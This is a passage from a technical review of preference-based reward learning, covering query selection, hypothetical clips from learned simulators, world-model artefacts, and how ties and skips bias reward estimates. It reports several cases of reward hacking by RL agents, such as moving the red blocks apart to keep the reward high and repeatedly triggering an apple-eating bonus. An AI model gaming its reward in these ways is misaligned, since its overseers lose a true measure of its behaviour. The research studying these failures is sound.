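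$$L_{\text{quad}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,a')+\ell(b,b')-\ell(a,b')-\ell(a',b)\big].$$

The method takes two queries at a time and moves each winner away from the other query's loser, while drawing the two winners together and the two losers together. Because it uses pairs of queries, 100 answers provide 4,950 training examples.

The quadrilateral loss may misplace some segments, because the winner of a comparison between two failures can be worse than the loser of a comparison between two successes. These errors should largely even out over many queries. A very good segment wins nearly all its comparisons and ends up among the winners, while a middling one wins about half and is likely to settle between the winners and the losers. In a small test on 1,000 points with random values between 0 and 1, the quadrilateral loss arranged the points smoothly from high to low.

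Two further terms keep the embedding usable. One makes the encoder retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's actions, and the other keeps the embeddings from growing without limit.

The system then uses rejection sampling, drawing candidates at random and keeping each with a probability that depends on its embedding distance. It divides the distances into intervals and uses past answers to estimate the share $c$ of pairs in each interval that were clear. The probability of keeping a candidate depends on the average of two weights, each normalised over all distances: one proportional to $\max(0,\,c-(1-c))$ and one proportional to $c/(1-c)$. If 80% of the pairs at some distance were clear, these weights are 0.6 and 4 before normalisation. At 40% they are 0 and 0.67, so the system still keeps a few pairs from distances where most queries were ambiguous. From the candidates it keeps,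 it chooses those with the most disagreement.

That last step matters for interpreting the results, because *CLARIFY* does not replace disagreement sampling. It filters the candidates first.

Because the method learns from skips, its results depend on why people skipped. If an annotator skips because one car is faster and the other is safer, the ambiguity loss moves the representations of the two clips closer together and makes queries with similar trade-offs less likely. A garbled clip would likewise end up close to whichever clip it was paired with. A project that records reasons for skips could apply the loss only when the annotator said the clips looked alike.

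### What the clearer queries achieved

Most of the experiments used a simulated teacher that skips a query if the two segments earn similar total rewards. The paper's "skip rate" sets the threshold for similarity, not the share of queries skipped. For segments of 50 steps with an average reward of 1 per step, a skip rate of 0.5 makes the teacher skip any pair whose totals differ by less than 25. The number of queries skipped depends on which pairs the system selects.

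At this setting, the teacher could answer 76% of *CLARIFY*'s queries on a task in which a robot arm turns a dial, but only 32% of those from OPRL, which uses disagreement sampling alone. *CLARIFY* had the highest average result on all nine tasks at a skip rate of 0.5 and on eight of nine at 0.7. Some tasks remained far from solved. With *CLARIFY*, the arm closed a box in 29% of attempts, compared with 8% for OPRL and 95% for a policy trained on the true reward.

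Picking only the pairs with the highest estimated clarity worked less well than rejection sampling. Success fell from 77.5% to 61% on the dial task, and from 68% to 49% on sweeping an object into a target area. Mu and colleagues suggest that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another. A hundred comparisons of a walking robot with a fallen one are easy to answer, but the reward model learns very little from them after the first few.

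People also found the filtered queries easier. On a task in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk, annotators gave feedback on 100 queries in each of three runs per method:

| Result with human annotators | *CLARIFY* | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered rather than skipped | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Total reward of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |

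If the accuracy figures cover only the answered queries, people gave about 55 correct and 8 wrong labels on 100 queries from *CLARIFY*, and about 36 correct and 18 wrong on 100 from OPRL. On the same task, the simulated teacher could answer 47% of *CLARIFY*'s queries but only 16% of OPRL's. People answered far more of OPRL's queries than the simulation would predict but got a third of those answers wrong, so *CLARIFY* helped them mainly by reducing wrong labels rather than skips.

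The test was small, and the annotators were the paper's authors, who knew the tasks well. They also followed instructions that ranked stability, movement and posture, criteria taken from the components of the true reward. Annotators with less guidance might skip more queries or disagree with the true reward more often.

### When ambiguous queries still help

An earlier result seems to conflict with the idea that ambiguous queries are a waste. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared ways of selecting queries for a simulated four-legged robot, with ten training runs for each. Selecting uncertain queries led to more ties from the simulated teacher than other methods did, but it also produced better policies.

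One possible explanation is that *B-Pref* trained on its ties, while *CLARIFY* discarded its skipped queries. When the reward models disagree about a pair, the half-and-half label for a tie corrects every model that predicted a clear winner. In *CLARIFY*, neither OPRL nor any other baseline trained its reward model on skipped queries, not even LiRE, which normally treats near-equal pairs as ties. Discarding a skipped query leaves the disagreement in place, so the system may choose another similar pair.

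This is not the whole explanation, because disagreement sampling is still useful without skips in the results of *CLARIFY*. Those results include both OPRL and MR, a baseline whose reward model has the same structure. The paper describes selection by disagreement for OPRL but not for MR.

| Task, at a skip rate of 0.5 | MR | OPRL | *CLARIFY* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 47% clear; 14% success | 32% clear; 57% success | 76% clear; 78% success |
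| Hammer a nail | 50% clear; 0.1% success | 13% clear; 15% success | 63% clear; 27% success |
| Sweep an object into a target area | 37% clear; 23% success | 26% clear; 61% success | 69% clear; 68% success |
| Walk | 36% clear; total reward 323 | 16% clear; total reward 646 | 47% clear; total reward 796 |

On all four tasks, OPRL got fewer usable answers than MR and still trained a better policy. This is the same pattern as in *B-Pref*, but here there was no training on ties. The MR figures may be unreliable, because another table in the paper lists OPRL's averages under MR's name. However, a third baseline, Preference Transformer, also got more usable answers than OPRL on these tasks and did worse, although it uses a different kind of reward model.

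Lost labels do not seem to explain why OPRL trails *CLARIFY* on the dial task, based on a rough comparison of runs with similar numbers of usable labels. OPRL got about 320 labels from 1,000 queries and reached 57% success. *CLARIFY* reached 77% with 500 queries and 60% with 100, which would be about 380 and 76 labels if the share of clear queries was the same as in its larger run. However, OPRL's results on this task varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

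On the sweeping task, the number of labels explains more of the difference between OPRL and *CLARIFY*. OPRL reached 61% with about 260 labels, while *CLARIFY* reached 54% with about 70 and 69% with about 340. With as many labels as OPRL, *CLARIFY* would probably have scored close to 61%.

The two papers are therefore compatible. *B-Pref* shows that uncertain queries are more useful than queries chosen without regard to uncertainty. *CLARIFY* shows that uncertain queries are even more useful if the system first removes many that the annotator would skip. It is still unclear how much of *CLARIFY*'s advantage would remain if OPRL could train on near-equal pairs as ties. Running both methods with and without such training would answer this question.

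### Telling the annotator what to look at

Some queries are hard because the annotator has too much to compare at once. Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. It should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. Two movements may differ in all four respects. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot choose pairs of movements that differ in the respect it is unsure about. The robot then tells the annotator to focus on that respect.

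The robot starts from a few human demonstrations. An existing method sorts the task's features into those the robot learned well from the demonstrations, those it learned poorly and those that are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-learned features, discards its beliefs about the poorly learned ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then selects queries by information gain. Because nearly all its remaining uncertainty concerns the poorly learned features, the pairs it selects differ mainly in those.

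Each query comes with an explanation, for example that the robot is uncertain about its distance from the person and that the annotator should focus on that distance. The robot must then interpret the answer as being about that feature alone. Its model of the annotator therefore gives all other features zero weight, so an answer about distance from the person does not change the robot's beliefs about the laptop.

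Twelve people tested the method on the coffee task. Each answered ten queries on each of two versions of the task, with and without the improved starting beliefs and with and without explanations. The improved starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. All conditions used the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study did not test what happens when the robot directs people to the wrong feature.

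Participants did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations. Some liked knowing what the robot was unsure about. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features on their own.

Simulations suggest that this complaint is justified. When the robot had learned all but one feature well from the demonstrations, explanations helped over the first few queries, but the quality of the learned reward then declined. The answers showed how the annotator felt about distance from the person but not how to weigh it against distance from the laptop. Merker and colleagues propose widening the annotator's focus as the robot learns, but have not yet tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions midway would confuse people.

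## Queries that show simulator artefacts

Most of the selection methods above choose among clips of what an agent has already done. If the task is dangerous, collecting such clips can cause harm. To learn from an annotator that driving off a cliff is bad, a reward model needs a clip of a car going over the edge or close to it, and an agent that learns by trial and error has to drive there to produce one. A learned dynamics model, a network that predicts what the agent would see after each action, can instead generate clips of events that never happened. But its predictions can be faulty, and the annotator then has to judge a blurred scene or an apple that vanishes for no reason.

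### Asking about behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The system first trains a dynamics model on recordings of an agent acting at random. It then uses the model to compose clips, and a user labels every step in them as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model, a set of neural networks, learns to predict these labels. Each label stands for a fixed reward. In a car-racing game, the rewards were 10 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for unsafe. The agent then plans its actions using both models.

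ReQueST composes four kinds of clips. Some maximise the disagreement between the networks, as in disagreement sampling. Some maximise the predicted reward, to expose reward hacking, behaviour that scores well but that the user would not want. Others minimise the predicted reward, to supply examples of danger, which ordinary behaviour rarely contains. The rest differ as much as possible from the clips the user has already labelled.

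In each case the system solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in the clip, $J$ measures how well the clip serves its purpose, and $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the probability that the learned model assigns to the sequence. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much higher $J$ must be for a less plausible clip to be worth showing. With $\lambda=1$, a clip that is 1,000 times less probable than another needs a $J$ that is 6.9 higher, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. With $\lambda=0.1$ the difference needed is only 0.69, and with $\lambda=0$ plausibility has no effect on which clip is chosen.

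When $\lambda$ is finite, the optimiser can adjust the states as well as the actions, so a car may jump to a place that no steering could take it. In the setting Reddy and colleagues label $\lambda=\infty$, the optimiser picks only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model computes the later states.

The best value of $\lambda$ depended on the task. It was $\lambda=\infty$ in the car-racing game and an intermediate value when the system synthesised images of handwritten digits. In a navigation task, which Reddy and colleagues had designed as a check that should give this result, $\lambda=0$ succeeded and $\lambda=\infty$ failed. The racing clips were the hardest to keep readable. Even high values of $\lambda$ produced incomprehensible clips until Reddy and colleagues started every clip from a real recorded state and tied each later state more closely to the dynamics model's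 predictions.

The plausibility term can't remove the dynamics model's own faults, because $p_\phi$ measures how probable a clip is according to that model. A model that usually predicts a smear of colour after 80 steps will assign it a high probability. Raising $\lambda$ therefore protects annotators from clips that the optimiser has distorted, but not from clips that the model gets wrong by itself.

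These experiments do not show how people cope with unreadable clips, because all the labels came from programs that knew the true reward. The clearest safety result came from the navigation task, whose dynamics Reddy and colleagues wrote by hand. The reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent visiting any of them, and the trained agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on real behaviour failed 75% of the time, which is unsurprising, since they started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test.

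### A test with human contractors

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST in a three-dimensional arena, using data from people. The agent has a first-person view and should eat three apples, two in the open and one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena. In another, it must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them sets the reward that a standard learning system receives.

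Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring and trying to avoid anything unsafe. The dynamics model was trained on their 15,000 recordings, each up to 15 seconds long. The model then generated 500 clips from random actions, and a contractor spent eight hours giving feedback on them. For a second round, the system searched for actions that would maximise or minimise the predicted reward and generated 100 clips of each kind. Feedback on those took two hours.

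The contractors gave their feedback as reward sketches. A contractor moves the mouse across a drawing area to play the clip forwards or backwards, while drawing a curve whose height shows how well the agent is doing at each moment. One sketch of a 50-frame clip gives 50 scores, one per frame, while a comparison gives a single answer for two segments. The reward model learns to predict each score from a single frame.

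To choose its actions, the agent samples 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each and adds up the predicted rewards for each. It carries out the first 50 actions of the best sequence and then plans again.

In the arena with the edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning with the true rewards ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations, and those during training were all slips by the contractors. When Rahtz and colleagues deleted the recordings with slips and repeated the whole procedure with new sketches, the resulting agent was about as safe as before. In the arena with the red blocks, the standard agent moved the blocks as far apart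 as it could, which kept its reward permanently high. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

The sketches were important to this result. With the original method's good, unsafe and neutral labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so those labels gave the reward model very few examples of success.

### Rules for clips that nobody can read

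The dynamics model often produced poor images. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The training objective probably contributed to this. It minimised the squared error of each pixel, and if an apple might be in either of two places, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a faint apple in both. A model trained on 100,000 recordings still had the same faults, which led Rahtz and colleagues to suspect its architecture rather than a lack of data.

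Other errors looked normal. If the red blocks were out of view in the first frame, the model generated blocks in arbitrary places. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this by always starting the agent with the real blocks in view.

The instructions warned contractors that clips might be blurred or distorted and told them not to worry about it. Contractors sketched on a scale from −10 to 10, which corresponds to rewards from −1 to 1.

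| What the clip shows | What to sketch |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5, rising to 7.5 and then 10 as the agent gets very close |
| The agent too close to the edge or a red block, or falling | −10 at once, even if an apple is near |
| A picture too blurred or distorted to follow | 0 |
| An apple that is partly missing, see-through or distorted | If in doubt, treat it as absent |
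| An apple that disappears as the agent approaches | 0 from then on |
| An apple that reappears when the agent backs away | Treat it as a new apple |

The rules help contractors label the same picture in the same way, but they include no skip option, so every unreadable frame becomes a training example with an ordinary score. A zero can mean that the agent faces a wall, that it has just eaten an apple, that an apple has vanished because of a fault, or that the contractor could not tell what was happening.

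### From a garbled frame to a bad plan

If the dynamics model renders a nearby apple as half transparent, a contractor who doubts it is there sketches a reward of 0, and one who accepts it sketches 5. If such frames get each label half the time, the reward model's best prediction is 2.5 (0.25 after rescaling), the score for a distant apple. If the reward model instead learns to treat faint apples as absent and solid ones as present, its score jumps whenever the apple fades in or out. Rahtz and colleagues saw the predicted rewards fluctuate as apples shimmered.

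These faults also affect planning, because the agent computes its rewards from frames that the same dynamics model predicts. Even with perfect labels, a plan can gain or lose reward because an apple flickers in the prediction.

A hand-written addition to the reward made exact scores matter more. The sketches reward the agent for being near an apple, so the best policy would be to stand beside one forever. To make the agent eat, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats a nearby apple and the apple disappears. An apple that vanishes through a fault can produce the same pattern, and the rules gave both cases the same label. One early false bonus would outweigh everything else in a plan, because the planner gives later rewards less weight and even 100 steps at the maximum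 reward of 1 add up to only 63.

Rahtz and colleagues report that the agent sometimes triggered the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and looking back to start again. In other cases, the predicted rewards were slightly off and the bonus did not trigger when it should have. The researchers do not report that vanishing apples triggered the bonus.

They suspect that the dynamics model's poor pictures caused most of the reward model's mistakes, but they acknowledge that contractors may also have found it hard to sketch precise values. None of their experiments separates the two causes or compares different labelling rules. Running the same action sequences in the real arena and having contractors sketch values for that footage too could separate the causes. It would also be useful to give half the contractors an "unreadable" button and train a separate reward model on each half's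 sketches.

### An invented example: the fall that dissolves

The rule that blur scores 0 can lead to a dangerous plan even if contractors always follow it and the reward model learns it perfectly. In an invented example, an agent near a cliff considers three plans of ten steps each. A distant apple scores 0.25 per step, a fall scores −1, and a wall or a blurred picture scores 0.

| Plan | What would really happen | What the simulator shows | Predicted total |
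|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent falls | A distant apple for five steps, then a clear fall for five | 1.25 − 5 = −3.75 |
| B | The agent falls | A distant apple for five steps, then a jumble of colours for five | 1.25 + 0 = 1.25 |
| C | The agent stays safe | A wall for ten steps | 0 |

The planner carries out B, which avoids the fall that the simulator shows clearly but leads to another that it fails to show.

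A harsher label would change the choice. If garbled frames score $g$ each, plan B totals $1.25+5g$, so it scores lower than the wall plan whenever $g$ is below −0.25. But suppose a fourth plan would take the agent safely to the apple, and the simulator shows the same five clear frames followed by the same garbled ones. That plan also totals $1.25+5g$, so no value of $g$ can separate it from the deadly plan B, because the garbled frames don't show where the agent is going. A label of −1 rules out both plans, and an agent whose long predictions usually become garbled might end up looking at walls.

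Dropping garbled frames from the training data avoids the false label but leaves $g$ unconstrained on those frames. The network still outputs some number for them, and if that number is 0.6, plan B totals 4.25.

A search for high predicted reward may then find these frames, because they are among the few inputs on which the reward model can be very wrong without any label to correct it. ReQueST also uses such a search to choose the clips for the next round of feedback. Under the published rules, a contractor would label a garbled clip 0, which would correct a score that was too high. If the project drops the clip, the score goes uncorrected and the next search can find the clip again.

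Comparisons have a similar problem. If annotators always prefer the readable clip, they will rank a clear fall above a blurred clip. If they call the pair a tie, training pulls the blurred clip's score towards that of the other clip, which may show a fall or an eaten apple. A skip leaves the blurred clip's score unconstrained, as dropping the frames does.

### Why error checks can miss it

To find bad labels, Rahtz and colleagues trained a small reward model on the sketches, ranked the sketches by training loss and inspected those with the highest loss, which tended to have serious problems. They corrected these sketches, retrained the model and ranked the sketches again, repeating the process until they found no more errors.

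The method works for slips because a mistaken sketch conflicts with other sketches of similar frames. It is much less useful against a rule that contractors apply consistently. If they give every blurred frame a 0, the reward model learns to predict 0 for blurred frames, so its loss on them is low.

The loss on sketches held back for testing was also a poor guide to the agent's performance, because the two correlated only weakly. Rahtz and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the sketched clips came from random or optimised actions, so they did not necessarily show the situations the agent would meet later. Second, the sketches were inconsistent, mostly because distances to apples are hard to judge, especially in poor pictures, and the bonus depended on exact values.

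Another problem is that if the test sketches also follow the labelling rule, a prediction of 0 for a fall that dissolves counts as correct. In the end, Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings based on how well the resulting agents did in the real arena. They point out that this would not be possible in a real-world application, where an untested agent could do damage.

### Sharper pictures, less obvious errors

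Robotics researchers now use large video models as learned simulators, usually called "world models". *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can spot danger in generated clips. The team used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace, then generated videos of what the robot would do. In one, the robot is told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touches a person's hand as it reaches for the block. In another, it closes a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the team recreated both scenes with real props, the robot behaved the same way.

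People also scored eight-second generated clips of ordinary tasks as successes or failures. Compared with real trials, their scores ranked eight versions of the robot's policy accurately but underestimated the success rates. The simulator modelled the robot's contact with small objects poorly, and in one clip an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

Success rates that are too low for every policy do little harm if the aim is only to rank the policies. Simulator errors matter more for reward learning if they affect some behaviours more than others. A reward model trained on simulated clips might learn to give low rewards to delicate grasps because the simulator renders them badly.

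Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, describe an error that is even easier to mistake for a real event. Their video model generates a long clip in short stretches and refers back to the first frame each time to keep the scene consistent. In unfamiliar scenes it relies too much on that frame, so an object the robot has already moved reappears in its old place. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, judged whether the robot had succeeded, and these "ghosts" corrupted its verdicts. To counter this, the researchers added more and more noise to the first frame as the clip went on, so that the video model relied more on recent frames.

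A rule about blur does not help with ghosts or invented objects, because these appear in sharp images. An annotator who sees a cup back on the table may reasonably conclude that the robot never picked it up.

The question put to annotators also matters more as simulated video improves. *WorldReward* (2026) trains a reward model on 50,000 pairs of clips, each pair generated by two different world models under the same conditions. For *WorldPhy* (2026), a benchmark of physical plausibility in robot videos, annotators compare two generated clips and may answer that they have no preference. Both comparisons are meant to show which simulator made the better video. In ReQueST, annotators have to judge the agent's behaviour, whatever the quality of the simulation. The two judgements can conflict, since a video of a robot dropping a cup can be convincing even though the behaviour is bad. If the instructions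 ask only which clip is better, some annotators may judge the video and others the behaviour.

### Removing bad clips before anyone sees them

The simplest remedy is to keep artefacts out of the queries. Shorter predictions help because errors build up over time. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot policies inside a world model, starts some of its imagined clips from recorded frames close to the decisive moment, especially frames where the current policy was about to fail. The model then has less to predict before anything important happens. For dangerous tasks, this approach requires real frames from near the danger, such as the edge of the cliff.

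A project can also screen clips automatically. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each imagined clip is from three hand-designed signals: mismatched image features, inconsistent depth and deviations from the expected path. Unreliable clips then count for less when the policy learns. This outperformed existing methods on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, but the paper acknowledges that its signals may miss some kinds of error.

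A reward model for video quality, such as the one in *WorldPhy*, could do the same job, but how well it agrees with people is still uncertain. One test used only 50 pairs from world models absent from its training data, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

Screening can also remove the clips that a project most needs. ReQueST is meant to show people dangerous situations, but careful contractors record few falls, so the dynamics model has few examples to learn from and may render falls badly. A strict filter would then delete many of them. The problem can also get worse during training. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, points out that a simulator that never changes fails most often in situations that only the improved policy reaches, and describes a system that deals with this by adding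 the updated policy's behaviour to the world model's training data.

A filter that removes clips from the queries also needs to cover the planner, because otherwise the clips remain available for planning. In the invented example, hiding the dissolving fall from annotators but not from the planner has the same effect as dropping the garbled frames.

### An "unreadable" label

When an annotator marks the unreadable part of a clip, the system gets information that would be lost if the annotator just recorded a zero. The system can train a second network to predict which frames people will find unreadable, and train the reward model on the remaining frames. The planner can then reject any plan that relies on unreadable frames, or stop counting rewards where the frames become unreadable and replan from there.

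Planning again is often better because it does not treat blur as good or bad. In the invented example, the first five steps of plan B are clear, so the agent could take two or three of them, look at the real scene and predict again from a position where the edge may be easier to see. This only works if the agent can still stop at that point. Rahtz and colleagues' agent carried out 50 steps before planning again, which might take it over the edge.

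Annotators don't apply an "unreadable" label to queries with ghosts or invented blocks, because they don't know that anything is wrong. No published experiment with ReQueST has compared this label with the zero rule, so its benefit has been argued for but not tested.

### Penalising uncertainty

A system can also lower the value of plans that its models are unsure about. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this for preferences over simulated behaviour. Their method is for settings such as intensive care, where a system can learn from past records but can't try out treatments on patients. It learns a dynamics model from the records, asks an expert to compare simulated courses of events, and then chooses the policy that maximises the expected value of

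$$\hat R(\tau)-u_R(\tau)-u_T(\tau).$$

Here $\hat R$ is the estimated reward. The penalty $u_R$ is the largest difference between the rewards that any two plausible reward models give to the same sequence. The penalty $u_T$ grows with the difference between plausible dynamics models' predictions of what happens next.

In the invented example, suppose the project dropped garbled frames from training and three reward models score each of them −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. The estimate is 0.2, and the penalty is the largest difference between two models' scores, 1.2, so each garbled frame has a value of $0.2-1.2=-1$ after the penalty. Plan B's value drops to −3.75, the same as that of the clear fall, and the planner chooses the wall.

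Now suppose that the project labelled blur as 0. All three reward models have learned this label, so $u_R$ is zero and plan B is back at 1.25. The zero rule makes the models agree where they should be uncertain. Only $u_T$ can still help, and only if the dynamics models disagree about what happens at the edge. If they were all trained on the same safe recordings, they may share the same mistake.

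These penalties apply when the system computes its policy, so they do not make the queries easier to read. Pace and colleagues assume that every query gets an answer and that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they don't account for clips the expert can't interpret. Errors may also be hard to see in settings like theirs, because a wrong prediction of a patient's blood pressure is a number and has no visible flaw such as blur.

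### Generating the same clip twice

Video models usually start from random noise, so the same actions can produce different clips. Wang and colleagues use this variation to check the imagined successes of a policy that controls a simulated or real robot arm. A vision-language model labels each imagined attempt a success or a failure. After each success, the system generates a new clip from the same actions with fresh noise, and it discards the attempt if the model labels the new clip a failure.

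The check improved success rates in all eight comparisons (four sets of simulated tasks, each with two versions of the world model), but the average gains were small. Average success rose from 49.4% to 52.3% with a world model that had never seen the test tasks, and from 54.5% to 57.1% with one that had seen ten demonstrations from each set. Success on long tasks, in which errors have more time to build up, rose by 5.0 and 5.8 percentage points. Each success rate came from 500 test episodes, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for a difference between two rates, so no single comparison is strong evidence. Generating clips took about 1.3 times as long with the check.

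The check catches fewer false successes when the error tends to repeat. It removes 80% of them if a second clip shows the same false success 20% of the time, but only 10% if the number is 90% because the model makes the same mistake regardless of the noise. Wang and colleagues found little benefit on tasks with new objects, where the untrained world model was too inaccurate to produce faithful clips. The check also cannot catch false failures, since it never regenerates an attempt that the judge marked as failed.

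The check has not been tried on preference queries, but it could filter them. The system could generate each segment twice and use the current reward model to rank the pair each time. If the ranking changes, the pair is probably unsafe to show. Rahtz and colleagues could not have used this check directly, because their dynamics model was deterministic and would have produced the same clip again. They could have trained several dynamics models and compared their predictions instead.

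A second clip also doesn't protect against a judge that makes the same mistake twice. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy learned only from a vision-language model's labels. Its predicted reward rose throughout training, but it never completed the task, because the model often labelled the task complete before the robot had finished. A judge like this could approve both versions of an unfinished attempt, and the check would keep it.

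## Training on skips and ties

A tie or skip affects the reward model only through how the training loss treats it. This treatment changes the size of the learned reward differences and, in bad cases, which segment gets the higher reward.

### Three treatments of a tie

The simplest treatment is to discard the query. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 did this by training only on pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better". A discarded query contributes no gradient, so a reward model that is wrongly confident about the pair stays confident unless other answers happen to correct it.

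The second treatment is the half-and-half label that Christiano and colleagues used. Let $d=R_1-R_2$ be the predicted difference between the two segments and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-\tfrac12$, so gradient descent moves $d$ towards zero. The gradient's magnitude is 0.38 when the predicted difference is 2 and never exceeds 0.5. The label treats every tie as evidence that the scores are exactly equal, although people also declare ties when the difference is small.

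The third treatment gives ties a probability of their own. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, is the one that Bıyık and colleagues used for their "About Equal" button. It assumes that the annotator perceives the difference with some random error and declares a tie below the threshold $\delta$. With $\theta=e^{\delta}$, the probabilities are

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-d}},\qquad P(2\succ 1)=\frac{1}{1+\theta e^{d}},$$

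$$P(\text{tie})=(\theta^2-1)\,P(1\succ 2)\,P(2\succ 1).$$

Setting $\theta=1$ gives the Bradley-Terry model, and a larger $\theta$ gives more ties.

The Davidson model, from 1970, starts from a different assumption. It requires the odds of choosing segment 1 over segment 2 to be $e^d$, just as they would be if no tie were on offer:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(1\succ 2).$$

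Here $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The table below uses $\theta=2$ and $\nu=0.5$, because each value makes two equally good segments tie a third of the time.

| Treatment of a tie | Predicted chance of a tie at $d=2$ | Pull towards equality at $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | None | 0 |
| Half-and-half label | None | 0.38 |
| Davidson, $\nu=0.5$ | 24% | 0.29 |
| Rao-Kupper, $\theta=2$ | 15% | 0.72 |

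A reversed label at the same predicted difference would have a pull of 0.88, so under Rao-Kupper an accidental tie on a clear pair does nearly as much damage as an accidental reversal. At very large differences, the Rao-Kupper pull approaches 1, while the Davidson and half-and-half pulls approach 0.5.

### How discarding ties exaggerates differences

Suppose an annotator answers according to Rao-Kupper with $\theta=2$, and segment 1 is truly 2 points better. The annotator prefers segment 1 with probability 0.787, declares a tie with probability 0.150 and prefers segment 2 with probability 0.063. If the project discards the ties and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the rest, the estimated difference is

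$$\log\frac{0.787}{0.063}=2.52.$$

The estimate is too high because ties replace a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Without a tie button, this annotator would follow their first impression and pick the better segment 88% of the time. When that impression is weak enough to become a tie, it favours the better segment only 63% of the time. The button therefore removes 47% of the wrong choices but only 11% of the right ones, and the remaining choices make the annotator look more decisive than they are.

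Half-and-half labels cause the opposite error. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that a Bradley-Terry model underestimates every difference if annotators follow Rao-Kupper but have to pick a side at random when they see a tie. Half-and-half labels have the same average effect as random picks, so the result also applies to them. In the example, the estimate is 1.83.

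Under the Davidson model, by contrast, discarding ties adds no bias. With $\nu=0.5$ and a true difference of 2, the annotator prefers segment 1 with probability 0.665 and segment 2 with probability 0.090. Dropping the ties loses about a quarter of the answers, but the odds between the two segments are still $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which matches the true difference.

| How the annotator really answers | Estimate after discarding ties | Estimate with half-and-half labels |
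|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, $\theta=2$ | 2.52 | 1.83 |
| Davidson, $\nu=0.5$ | 2.00 | 1.31 |

Discarding ties can change which policy is best because it distorts reward differences unevenly. Multiplying every difference by the same positive number would leave the best policy unchanged. Under Rao-Kupper with $\theta=2$, a true difference of 0.5 becomes 0.66, a third too large, while a difference of 5 becomes 5.68, only 14% too large. An agent needs ten gains of 0.5 to make up for one loss of 5 under the true values, but only nine under the estimated ones.

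The estimated differences are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose segment A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C. Discarding ties gives an estimate of 2.52 for each of these differences, but 4.67 for the difference between A and C, which is less than their sum of 5.04. No set of scores can match all three estimates, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs the system queried.

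### Why the annotator skipped

Skips raise the same problem, with less information about the cause. Discarding them adds no bias if, for any given pair, the chance of a skip doesn't depend on which side the annotator would have chosen. Skips meet this condition when they happen because the video failed to load or the annotator was about to take a break.

When an annotator skips because the clips look alike, the skip probably depends on how strong their impression was. If so, it works like a Rao-Kupper tie, and discarding it exaggerates the estimated difference in reward between clips. CLARIFY also uses skips to learn which pairs are hard, but it fits its reward model to the remaining answers, so it can exaggerate differences in the same way.

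Annotators also leave a gap in the data if they skip every pair in which both segments are poor. The answers they do give remain unbiased, but almost none compare one bad segment with another. The reward model then has little data for ranking failures, which is a problem early in training, when most behaviour is a failure.

Skips do the most harm when they depend on the answer the annotator would have given. In an invented example, 60 of 100 annotators privately prefer a car that drives fast past a school, and 40 prefer a slower car. Half of those who prefer the fast car skip the query because they would rather not say so. That leaves 30 answers for the fast car and 40 for the slow one, so the reward model learns a reward 0.29 higher for the slow car. With all 100 answers, it would have learned a reward 0.41 higher for the fast car. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models cannot produce this reversal,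 because both assume that ties depend only on the size of the difference in reward.

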